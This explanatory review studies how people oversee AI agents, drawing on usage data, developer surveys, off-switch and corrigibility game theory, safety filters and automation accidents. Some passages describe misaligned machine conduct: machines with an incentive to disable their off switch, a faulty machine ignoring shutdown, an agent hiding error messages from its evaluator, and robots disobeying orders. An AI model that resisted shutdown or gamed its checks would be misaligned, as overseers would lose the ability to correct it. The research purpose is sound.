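*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment, by Yan, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. They explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done.

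### What usage data can and cannot show

Anthropic also reports that, in ordinary use, Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, up from 93 per cent in an earlier report. Users start a quarter of interactive sessions with the prompts switched off.

An approval rate of 97 per cent, by itself, shows very little about how well a user checks an agent's requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 30 of them harmful. A perfect reviewer refuses exactly those 30 and approves 97 per cent. A user who refuses 30 requests at random also approves 97 per cent, but on average she stops only about one of the harmful ones. If only five requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5 per cent. Measuring the quality of review therefore requires knowing which requests were harmful.

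A comparison within Claude Code is more informative. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval, so they are clearly willing to disagree with the agent when they understand and care about what it shows them. This does not prove that they neglect the other prompts, because a plan leaves much more room for differences of taste than a request to list the files in a folder.

In earlier data, from late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic found that people manually approved fewer actions and interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (the work that follows one instruction) in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5 to about 9 per cent.

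Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving every step and watch for trouble instead. This is plausible, and the change would often be sensible. But the figures could also arise because people who dislike automatic approval give up on the product before their 750th session. The figures also do not measure whether users interrupted at the right moments, and nobody can count the times a user should have interrupted but did not. Claude sorted a sample of the interruptions by reason. In 32 per cent, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

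The volume of work limits how much anyone could check. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, found that one instruction set off around ten actions on average and produced 2,400 words of output, which would take about ten minutes to read at an ordinary speed. The study also estimates that people make about 70 per cent of decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of decisions about how to do it. Running the command that deleted the folder user's contract was a decision about how to do the task.

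All these figures come from one company's products, and they describe how people behaved when overseeing agents. Logs record what people clicked, but not whether they read or understood what they were approving. Claude itself produced many of the classifications, because Anthropic's privacy rules prevent its staff from reading the sessions.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Researchers can use surveys to study whether people read and understand an agent's work, but the answers reflect what people believe or admit about themselves. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote. Yet 61 per cent of this group often approved at least one type of action, such as running a destructive command or opening a file of passwords, without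 looking at it closely. The figure for the other developers was 67 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A developer who reads every line of the finished code can still miss a command the agent ran, such as one that deleted a file or sent data to another computer, because the command may leave no trace in the code. Only 20 per cent of respondents said they kept or examined a log of the agent's actions.

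Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who had not. The difference remained when Wu and colleagues controlled for how long and how often people had used agents, which might have affected both how many problems they heard about and how many actions they approved. Developers who worked on systems where a failure could injure someone also reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action.

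People who know the risks may be more honest about their habits, and the sample consisted of volunteers, so these findings do not show that awareness makes people careless. Still, the survey makes it doubtful that warnings alone would help. Developers who examined a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code were less likely to approve several of the more dangerous types of action without close checking. Wu and colleagues suggest that the comparison gives people something concrete to check, but careful people may also be more likely to look at comparisons.

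### How professional developers oversee agents

The best source on the reasons for these habits is *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026). In the summer of 2025, the researchers interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of whom worked at the same technology company as they did.

The developers began overseeing the agent well before it had produced anything to review. They wrote standing instructions, listed actions the agent must never take, and worked out a plan with it. They also split large jobs into small ones so that each result would be easier to check. Most of them paid the agent little attention while it worked. Some who did see it going wrong tried to correct it, failed, and had to start again with a better instruction.

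Developers did most of their checking at the end, and found it harder than checking their own work. One compared it to reading someone else's handwriting. Another spent a long time on a very small change, something like a font size, because he had not written the code around it. Each time the developers asked the agent to fix a problem, they felt they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else.

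They coped by taking shortcuts, of which Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four.

Many developers treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it then did. Relying on the plan focuses their effort where they have the most influence, but an agent can depart from its plan, and a plan leaves out details that may matter. For example, a plan to "remove duplicate files" leaves unclear whether the files go to the trash or are permanently deleted.

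They also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. This is efficient, but several developers pointed out that it works only if the tests are good, and one insisted that people must take full responsibility for the tests. People who rely on passing tests will miss a silent defect, because the tests don't catch it. Participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues had a warning that their tests were incomplete, but some still relied on them.

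A third shortcut was to skim the code, the agent's explanation or its summary for anything that looked odd. Skimming can catch an unnecessary function or a missing file, but is less likely to catch an error that looks normal. An agent's summary also may not match what the agent did.

Finally, developers trusted the agent more on subjects they did not know. One had released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had read every line and thought the code "looked legit". He was in much the same position as the beginners in the experiment, who could run checks but were less able to judge what the results meant. When developers were unsure, some gave the same task to two agents and took agreement as a good sign, which is reasonable unless both agents have learned the same mistake.

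Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as the only practical way to supervise systems that produce more than a person can read, not as laziness. The interviews cannot show how many errors got through as a result. They are also more than a year old, and these developers gave their agents fairly small tasks. Longer tasks would make each shortcut more tempting because it would save more work.

### Whose needs the agent is built around

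Mitchell and colleagues argue that the fault lies mainly in how companies build agents. An agent's display lists its reasoning, tools, commands and messages between components, roughly in the order they occur and much faster than anyone can read. But the person supervising needs to know what has changed, what is about to happen, whether she can undo it and where her judgement would make a difference.

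A person supervising an agent must authorise its actions and foresee their consequences while also trying to get her own work done. Mitchell and colleagues expect people under that pressure to fall back on quick, automatic judgements. They also argue that supervising agents gradually wears down the skills that supervision requires, which matters most when a person has to take over.

They also describe a feedback loop. Companies may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well, and train later versions on it. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to skim, which will make the next users less careful. This resembles the case of the agent that learned to hide error messages because its evaluator could see only a log, except that here the evidence is available and the user is too tired to read it.

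The experiment on silent defects suggests that people may adapt to checking agents' work to some extent, since participants did better after they saw their results. But people rarely get such prompt and accurate feedback at work. Mitchell and colleagues argue that checking an agent differs from learning to judge the pages a search engine returns, because the user must authorise the agent's actions as they happen. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust.

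Another objection is that better displays and explanations would solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and several of their own proposals are of this kind. But they doubt that these are enough, because a tired person may not read an explanation, and an explanation can increase trust without improving judgement. The training video that made people accept more faulty writing suggestions may have had this effect.

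Their position paper has no experiment of its own. Its claim about design fits the evidence on approval prompts well. The feedback loop is a reasonable prediction from how developers train these systems, but nobody has yet shown it in a deployed agent.

### When it makes sense not to check

A user who checked everything would lose most of the benefit of having an agent. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69 per cent of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents write. Thorough checking is also not always worth the effort. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed closely examined changes to large existing systems, but let agents run freely on throwaway prototypes. The software practitioners Salerno and colleagues studied adjusted their scrutiny to the importance of the task, the possible consequences, the time available and their trust in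 the agent.

A simple calculation shows when this is rational. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, L the loss if it goes ahead, d the chance that a check would catch the harm, and c the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile when

p × d × L > c

Suppose 2 per cent of an agent's actions are harmful and a check catches half of them. If the user can undo a harmful action in 10 minutes, a check saves 0.02 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.1 minutes on average, so even a one-minute check takes longer than it saves. If a harmful action would destroy 40 hours of work, the same check saves 24 minutes on average, so it is worth spending five minutes on it.

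Now suppose that fatigue has reduced d from one half to one in twenty. Checking the dangerous action saves only 2.4 minutes on average, which is less than the five minutes the check takes. The action is still just as dangerous, so the user needs a better check or a backup that reduces L. Every prompt about a harmless action also does hidden harm if it leaves her less attentive to the prompt that matters.

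The calculation is only as accurate as the user's estimates of these numbers, which come from her mental model. The user with the folder thought she could recover deleted files, so she would have put L at a minute or two and skipped the check. Participants in the experiment on silent defects were about equally confident on easy and hard tasks, so they could not tell which ones needed more attention. Selective checking therefore fails in the same cases as the other safeguards, unless something other than the user's own impression helps select what she checks.

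Users benefit most from knowing which actions they cannot undo. These may be rare. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude made that estimate without much of the context for each action, and deleting a file may be harmless or disastrous depending on whether a copy exists. But if the true figure is near 1 per cent, a user could closely check every irreversible action, provided that the agent identified them correctly and described their effects in plain language.

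Checks also have to be able to catch the errors that matter. A passing test is useful if the user knows which requirements it covers, because she can then spend her time checking the others. For the billing program, a note that no test included a refund would have led her straight to the defect.

If she never looks at an agent's routine edits, she won't know if they get worse after an update, and her estimate of p will go out of date. She could find out by checking a few at random, as long as she can still judge whether they are right.

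## Stopping an AI system or taking over from it

A user who sees an agent going wrong can still limit the damage by stopping it or taking over the task. An off switch helps only if the agent leaves it working and the user presses it at the right moments.

Russell uses the example of a robot that fetches coffee to explain why a machine might interfere with its own off switch. The robot cannot fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so a sufficiently capable robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable the switch, even without an instinct for self-preservation. The off-switch game shows how uncertainty about the goal can remove that reason.

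### The off-switch game

The game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised has one machine, one person and one possible action. The action is worth U to the person. She knows U, while the machine has only probabilities for it. As in the assistance game, the machine's aim is to get her what she wants. It moves first and has three choices:

- It can act at once, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
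- It can propose the action and wait. She then either allows it, which is worth U, or switches the machine off, which is worth 0.

Suppose she judges perfectly. She allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is worth whichever is larger, U or 0. For any value of U, that is at least as good as acting and at least as good as switching off. The same must then hold on average:

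E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The right-hand side is the best the machine can do alone. The machine therefore never does worse by deferring to her, and it does better whenever it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, because her decision gives it information about U.

If an action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, acting is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1) on average. Deferring to a perfect human judge is worth 10p, because she blocks every harmful action. When p is 0.6, acting is worth 2 and deferring is worth 6. When p is 0.9, acting is worth 8 and deferring is worth 9, so even a machine that assigns a 90% probability to the action being good has a reason not to disable its off switch.

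### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose that she judges the action correctly only with probability q, whether it is good or bad. The machine gains 10 when the action is good and she allows it, and loses 10 when it is bad and she allows it. Deferring is then worth

10pq − 10(1 − p)(1 − q) = 10(p + q − 1)

Subtracting the value of acting from the value of deferring leaves 10(q − p). Deferring is therefore better than acting only if q exceeds p, that is, if she is more likely to be right about the action than the action is to be good.

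| Average value | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 2 | 8 |
| Defer to someone right 80% of the time | 4 | 7 |
| Defer to someone right 95% of the time | 5.5 | 8.5 |
| Defer to someone who is always right | 6 | 9 |

A person who is right 80 per cent of the time doubles the value of the machine's work when p, the share of its proposals that are good, is 0.6. She lowers that value when p is 0.9, because out of 100 proposals she blocks 8 harmful ones but also 18 good ones. So as a machine gets better at its job, the person needs better judgement for her approval to be worth waiting for.

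The result also depends on how large the loss from a bad action would be. If that loss were 100 instead of 10, a machine with p at 0.9 should defer to anyone who is right more than about 53 per cent of the time. It is therefore worth consulting even a mediocre judge before taking an action that could do severe harm.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the opposite case with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. They also derive a more general formula, for a machine whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

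Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Δ is how much better it is for the machine to defer to the person than to make its best choice alone. π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U, and its slope, π′, is how quickly that probability rises with U. C is the event that she overrules the machine's best guess. The machine has more reason to defer when it is uncertain and she is more likely to allow better actions. It has less reason when it is confident and she often overrules it.

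Designers can't solve the problem by making machines as uncertain as possible. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, a machine that was more uncertain than the evidence justified was more likely to wait but produced less value, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### Careless errors and false beliefs

The formula also shows why a false belief can do more harm than carelessness. A careless person still allows good actions more often than bad ones, but someone with a false belief may do the reverse, stopping harmless actions that look alarming and allowing harmful ones that look routine. When that happens, the average slope is negative, and deferring to the person is the worse choice however uncertain the machine is.

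A user might fear long, unfamiliar commands but think that "delete" can always be undone. She would then refuse a long command that backs up her files and approve a short one that erases them. If she is right about such actions only 10 per cent of the time and p is 0.6, deferring to her is worth 10(0.6 + 0.1 − 1) = −3, acting without her is worth 2, and doing nothing is worth 0.

She might still be right in 95 per cent of her decisions, because most of them do not involve deleting files. A machine that relied on this average would defer to her in the cases where her judgement was worst.

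Careless errors are also easier to repair. If three people each judge correctly 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time. But if all three hold the same false belief, they make the same mistakes, and the majority is no more accurate than any one of them.

In this example, a machine with information about her false belief could earn 5 by doing the opposite of what she decided, but few people would want a machine that treats "stop" as "go". It would be safer for the machine to use that information to correct her before she decides.

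### When each side sees something different

In the original game, the person knows everything that matters about the action, but in practice an agent has often seen things its user has not.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot about to pull an item from a high shelf. The robot's sensors show that a bracket is failing and the stack will probably fall, but the operator on the floor can't see this. She values the job at +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is failing, and she puts the chance of failure at 30 per cent. Her expected value for the job is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49, so she would let the robot go ahead.

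The robot could ask her, but if she treats the question as routine, it doesn't change her estimate and she approves. Since asking also has a downside, the robot pulls the item without asking. The accident happens even though the robot has detected the danger, shares the operator's interests and would have accepted her decision to stop.

Tong proposes making the robot's question a credible warning. If the robot and operator share a convention that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the operator learns of the danger from being asked and stops the job. This works only if questions are rare enough to be informative, and approval prompts for harmless actions are too frequent for that. Without such a convention, the operator can still learn from experience that the robot's fast retrievals tend to drop loads, but only after stacks have fallen.

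Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, found that when each side has private information, even a perfectly rational user should not always have the last word. In their File Deletion Game, an agent has code that will delete some files for a user. She knows which version of the operating system she runs, and the agent knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

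| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the user can base her decision only on her version. She refuses on version 1.0, where the average is −1, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is +2. The overall average is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The agent does best if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75.

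Telling the user more doesn't always make the agent defer more. In a version of the game with three operating systems, the best plan is for the agent to ask about both kinds of code when the user knows only the first digit of her version number, but about only one kind when she knows the whole number. Knowing the whole number raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3, even though the agent consults her less.

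Garber and colleagues also proved that an agent can always defer to the user without loss if it can tell her everything it has observed. The proof assumes that she understands what the agent tells her, so a complete message that she can't follow would not be enough. *Human Control* (2023) relies on similar assumptions to prove that an assistance-game agent will shut down when it should. Among other things, the agent must know what the user has observed, and she must never ask for a shutdown that isn't needed. A user with a false belief about the system could easily break the second condition.

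### What happens when the machine's model is wrong

A machine's model of a person can also be wrong. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that infers what a person wants from their orders and then decides whether to obey. They proved that the best robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise, the robot can do better by sometimes disobeying, provided its model of the person is correct.

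In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot that did not know about some things the person cared about obeyed too little and could do worse than a robot that followed every order blindly. A robot whose model included irrelevant considerations obeyed more than necessary, but still did better than a blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should "err on the side of obedience".

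They also proposed a way for a robot to detect that its model is inadequate. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether its model, given each order alone, would have led it to obey. If the model often would not have, it is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) objects that this check can fail too. Suppose the robot's software records a good action and a bad one under the same name. The robot will predict the person's orders perfectly, pass the check, and then carry out the bad action.

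Carey's main example involves a simple programming error. A machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. In one machine out of ten, the error reverses a sign, so the machine assigns the risky action a value of 2 or 54. The faulty machine is uncertain what the person wants, as the theory recommends, but it rates the risky action higher in both cases. Nothing the person says can change its choice, so it ignores an instruction to shut down. Half of the faulty machines will lose 50, an average loss of 2.5 across all machines, which is more than the working machines can gain.

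If engineers instead build the machine so that a shutdown command always works, she can order the safe action and shut down any machine that disobeys, which earns 0.9 on average. This design still fails if the machine can avoid situations where the command takes effect. Carey therefore argues for a small shutdown module that is simple enough for engineers to verify, keeps working when the rest of the program is wrong, and gives the machine no incentive to remove it.

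### A machine that always stops when told

These results support building a machine that stops on command even when it expects the person to be wrong. The comparison between p and q assumes the machine knows both numbers, but they come from its own model, which may contain the error the person is trying to correct.

When a machine estimates p at 0.9 and its user is right 80 per cent of the time, deferring to the user loses 1 point per action if the estimate is sound and gains 3 if the true figure is 0.5. Deferring is therefore better overall if more than a quarter of these estimates should have been 0.5. It is also much easier for people to test whether a machine stops when told than whether it ignores them only when it should.

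*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives this policy a mathematical form. It proves that, across a broad class of situations, no single reward can make an agent meet all five standard criteria for corrigibility (openness to correction and shutdown). It instead proposes giving the agent separate goals and ranking safety strictly above the task, so that no amount of success at the task can justify resisting shutdown.

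Under this policy, the machine will obey mistaken orders to stop, losing the value of good work each time, and whoever can reach the switch will have power over it. Milli and colleagues point out that a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is driving too fast in snow, but should not let a child switch it to manual by accident. Designers can reduce these problems by applying the rule only to orders to stop, and only when they come from people with the authority to give them. An agent can accept every such order and still question an order to delete something.

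### Why stopping is not always safe

The off-switch game gives stopping a value of zero, which assumes that the world returns to normal when the machine is switched off. That assumption is reasonable for an agent that has not started work, but wrong for a car in the fast lane or an agent that has moved half the records in a database. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya and Bland (2025) make a similar criticism of current AI safeguards, most of which detect a dangerous output and then simply refuse to act.

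The earlier result can reverse if stopping carries a penalty. With p at 0.6 and a person who is right 80 per cent of the time, deferring was worth 4 and acting 2. She stops 44 of every 100 proposals. If each stop carries a penalty of 5, the value of deferring falls to 1.8, slightly less than that of acting without asking her.

Designers need to give an AI system something safe to do when it stops. A self-driving car can pull over. An agent can finish or reverse the step it is on, record what it has changed and then wait. A user who presses "stop" also needs to know what the system will do.

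### Handing over control

Sometimes the task has to continue, and the person must take over. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that people can lose control of a fast machine because they act too slowly. By the time a driver has sensed a danger and reacted, the car may already have hit the wall. Wiener's better-known warning, which Russell quotes, follows from this. If we can't interfere effectively with a machine, Wiener wrote, we "had better be quite sure" that we gave it the right purpose.

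In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But physical skills deteriorate without practice, and people remember knowledge best when they use it often. An expert who has spent years watching a machine may have become a beginner at running the plant by hand. The operator is also likely to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal operation.

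Bainbridge also cited research showing that even a motivated person can't pay close attention to a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Operators also need time to understand the state of a process before they can control it. In manual plants, they would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what was going on. When an automatic system fails without warning, operators don't have that time. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may require the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

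Researchers have measured takeover delays most thoroughly in automated driving. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about three seconds. A car moving at 120 kilometres an hour travels about 100 metres in that time. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they were holding a phone or other device.

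Drivers vary widely in how long they take to resume control from an automated car. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take over when there was no emergency. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds. The median was about 4.6 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and 6.1 for those who were reading. A system designed for the typical driver would give the slowest ones far too little time.

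In another simulator study, *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds after taking the wheel to steer steadily again. Takeover time measures how soon a driver acts, which may be before she understands the situation. Most of this evidence comes from simulators, where people expect something to happen and can't be hurt, so drivers on a long, dull journey may be slower.

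A good handover needs an early warning, a clear explanation of what is happening and why the machine is giving up control, and a person who is still able to do the job. It must also be obvious who is in control at each moment. The person may not respond, so the machine needs a safe fallback. United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, gives drivers at least 10 seconds to take over in ordinary cases before the car begins to stop itself.

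The same needs arise with software agents, though usually without the danger of a crash. A user who takes over from a coding agent after 200 steps has to find out which files it changed, which commands it ran and which jobs it left half done. She can take her time if the agent has paused in a safe state, but she has to work quickly if it has left a company's website offline.

### Treating the person and the machine as one system

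A machine can avoid some emergencies by considering how the person will react to what it does. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, propose treating the person and the machine as one feedback system, in which the machine's output changes what the person does, and the person's response changes what happens next. They give the example of a child who asks a chatbot how to make popcorn. Telling the child to put the kernels in a bowl is harmless by itself, but the child may choose a metal bowl and then put it in the microwave. The chatbot should specify a microwave-safe bowl at the start.

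The proposal borrows the safety filter from control engineering, where it already protects aircraft and robots. The filter has three parts. A fallback policy aims only to avoid disaster. A monitor checks each action the AI proposes and predicts whether the fallback could still keep things safe afterwards. An intervention rule lets the action go ahead if so and replaces it with a safer one if not.

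To find the best possible fallback, Bajcsy and Fisac imagine a game against an opponent who chooses the person's most dangerous plausible responses:

V(z) = max over AI policies, min over human responses, min over time of ℓ(z_t)

Here z is the AI's internal picture of the situation, and ℓ measures how far that picture is from a failure. A negative ℓ means a failure may have occurred. V is the smallest margin the AI can guarantee. If V(z) is zero or more, some policy keeps the person safe whatever she does within the predicted limits.

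They prove that a filter with an accurate monitor maintains safety indefinitely if it starts from a safe state and the person's behaviour stays within those limits. If the limits include everything a person could physically do, the chatbot can hardly recommend anything, but if they are too narrow, the guarantee no longer holds once the person does something outside them. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest that designers might exclude reckless acts, such as doing something harmful while aware of the consequences. Whether an act is reckless then depends on what the user understands. An adult who knows about metal in microwaves would be reckless to use the metal bowl, but the child would not, so the filter has to allow for the child using it.

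The guarantee also covers only failures that the AI can recognise. If the AI's internal model doesn't show that a user has lost something she needs, the filter will indicate no problem.

Later experiments have tested parts of this idea. In *Safety with Agency* (2025), Oh, Lidard and colleagues had 83 people drive in a realistic racing simulator. One group had a conventional filter, which took over completely at the last moment. Another had a filter that changed the driver's steering and pedal inputs only as much as needed to keep the car safe. A third group drove without help.

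Drivers with the gentler filter had almost no failures, and significantly fewer than drivers without help, although the difference in collisions alone could have been due to chance. The gentler filter was active 30 per cent of the time and the conventional one 20 per cent, but the gentler filter's average correction was about 40 per cent smaller. Its drivers felt more in control than those with the conventional filter, and their sense of control did not differ significantly from that of drivers without help.

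This is good evidence that a machine can step in without making the driver feel overruled. It does not test whether a filter can predict a confused person's next move, because the filter did not explicitly model the driver's intentions. Pandya and Bland come closer to Bajcsy and Fisac's wider proposal. They trained filters that replace a language-model agent's risky actions with safe ones instead of refusing, and the filters reliably prevented collisions and bankruptcies in simulated driving and online commerce. Neither experiment settles the harder problem of predicting how a real user with a false belief will respond in conversation.

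Filters may also bring back Bainbridge's problem. Oh and colleagues warn that drivers who use filters for a long time could come to depend on the help and not learn to drive well without it. For example, a driver whose car always brakes in time for a sharp corner has little reason to learn where to brake.

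## Accidents in which the user misunderstood the system

The idea that users' false beliefs cause harm is harder to test with real accidents than with games and simulators, because an accident nearly always has several causes. A pilot who misunderstands the automation may also be tired, and a driver who expects too much of a car may also be looking for a phone. Vehicles often record what the machine and the person did from second to second, so investigators can reconstruct those actions well. They have more trouble establishing what the person believed, since the evidence is mostly the person's own account afterwards.

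### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 flown by Asiana Airlines hit a seawall while landing at San Francisco. Three passengers died and 49 other people suffered serious injuries. *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, a summary by the US National Transportation Safety Board, explains how the crew lost automatic control of the plane's speed without noticing.

The plane was too high on its approach, so the pilot flying chose an autopilot mode that he expected to bring it down faster. But the altitude set in the autopilot was above the plane, so the plane began to climb. He switched off the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. That put the autothrottle, which normally adjusts engine power to keep a chosen speed, into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change. According to KQED, Asiana later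 said that the pilot and co-pilot had reasonably believed the autothrottle would keep the plane flying fast enough to land.

The pilot was wrong twice about what a command would do. The first mistake was obvious because the plane climbed when he wanted it to descend. The second was much harder to notice because the plane had been flying faster than its landing speed. For a while the pilots wanted it to slow down, and it would have done so whether or not the autothrottle was working. Its speed reached the correct 137 knots at about 500 feet and then kept falling.

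By then the engines were also still idling, and the plane was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute when it needed about 700. Asiana's procedures called for the crew to abandon the landing if the approach was not stable at 500 feet. At its rate of descent, the plane would take 15 seconds to drop from 500 feet to 200, roughly where the crew realised they were too low and too slow. They did not try to climb away until the plane was below 100 feet and could no longer do so.

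The NTSB's probable cause included the accidental loss of speed control, the badly managed descent, the poor monitoring of airspeed and the late decision to abandon the landing. The NTSB also listed fatigue, poor communication, weak supervision by the instructor pilot and too little training in visual approaches. It put some of the responsibility on Boeing and Asiana, because Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described a complex system inadequately, which made this kind of error more likely.

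Robert Sumwalt, a member of the board, rejected the idea that the crew was incompetent. The pilot flying had more than 10,000 hours of experience. AIN's *Asiana 214* reports that Sumwalt thought the pilot had expected the aircraft to do something "it was not designed to do", and that training may have misled him. A ground instructor had described the change to HOLD as an anomaly, although it was part of the design.

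### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's sensors and a camera facing the operator.

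| Seconds before impact | The automated system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian and labels her a vehicle | |
| 5.2 | A laser sensor labels her an unknown object; the software assumes she is not moving | |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The label switches between "vehicle" and "other" | |
| 2.6 | The label changes to "bicycle" | |
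| 1.5 | The label returns to "other", now partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it | |
| 1.2 | The label returns to "bicycle", fully in the car's path; it is too late to steer around it, and a one-second pause begins | |
| About 1 | | Looks back at the road |
| 0.2 | The pause ends; the first alert sounds and a gradual slowdown begins | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the steering wheel |

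The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles an hour, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of where the object had been, so it could not detect that the pedestrian was moving steadily across the road. Uber had also not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber built in the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. During the pause, the software checked the hazard or waited for the operator to act, but it gave her no signal that it was waiting. When the alert sounded, she had a fifth of a second to react, and drivers take about three seconds on average to resume control.

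The operator had spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the console, where she had put her phone. In the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. The NTSB found that her failure to watch the road was the probable cause and called it a typical effect of automation complacency. It said Uber contributed by failing to assess the risks, oversee its operators or guard against this kind of inattention. It also listed as contributing factors the pedestrian's crossing, which drugs may have influenced, and Arizona's weak oversight of vehicle testing.

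The checking step failed in Tempe, but probably not because of a misunderstanding. The NTSB found that the operator's knowledge of the automated system was not a factor. About 19 minutes before the crash, however, the system sounded an alert because it was about to disengage, and she took control three seconds later. An operator could learn from such alerts that the car will make a sound whenever she has to take over, which was untrue in the crash. The NTSB did not attribute the crash to such a belief.

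### What Tesla drivers expected of Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead, while the driver must supervise constantly. In an investigation that ended with NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, reviewed 956 crashes. It set aside 489 of them, for example because there was too little information, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. The other 467 fell into three groups:

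- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or to hit less hard.
- In 145, the car left a road where grip was poor, such as a wet one.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident.

In the last group, as in the Asiana crash, people turned off the automation without meaning to. NHTSA concluded that a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes. Misuse apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. The agency attributed the gap to Autopilot's design, which encouraged confidence by doing much of the driving and being easy to switch on, but did little to ensure that drivers paid attention.

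NHTSA drew on crash records, tests of the cars, comparisons with other manufacturers' systems and the judgement of human-factors specialists. This evidence shows what drivers did more directly than what they believed. A driver may know that Autopilot can miss an obstacle and still look away, because nothing went wrong on the last hundred trips. Tesla responded in December 2023 by recalling about two million cars to strengthen the warnings, and NHTSA then opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

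In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour, killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend. "I trusted the technology too much," McGee testified, according to AP's *Looming over two cases threatening Musk's car company is a single question*. He had believed the car would warn him of anything in front of it and brake.

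McGee had pressed the accelerator, which overrode the speed set in the cruise control but left some Autopilot features on. The two sides disagreed about which ones, and in particular about whether automatic emergency braking was still available, according to a 2025 order by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. McGee was wrong about the effect of his command if pressing the pedal had turned the braking off, or about the car's capabilities if the braking was available but did not respond.

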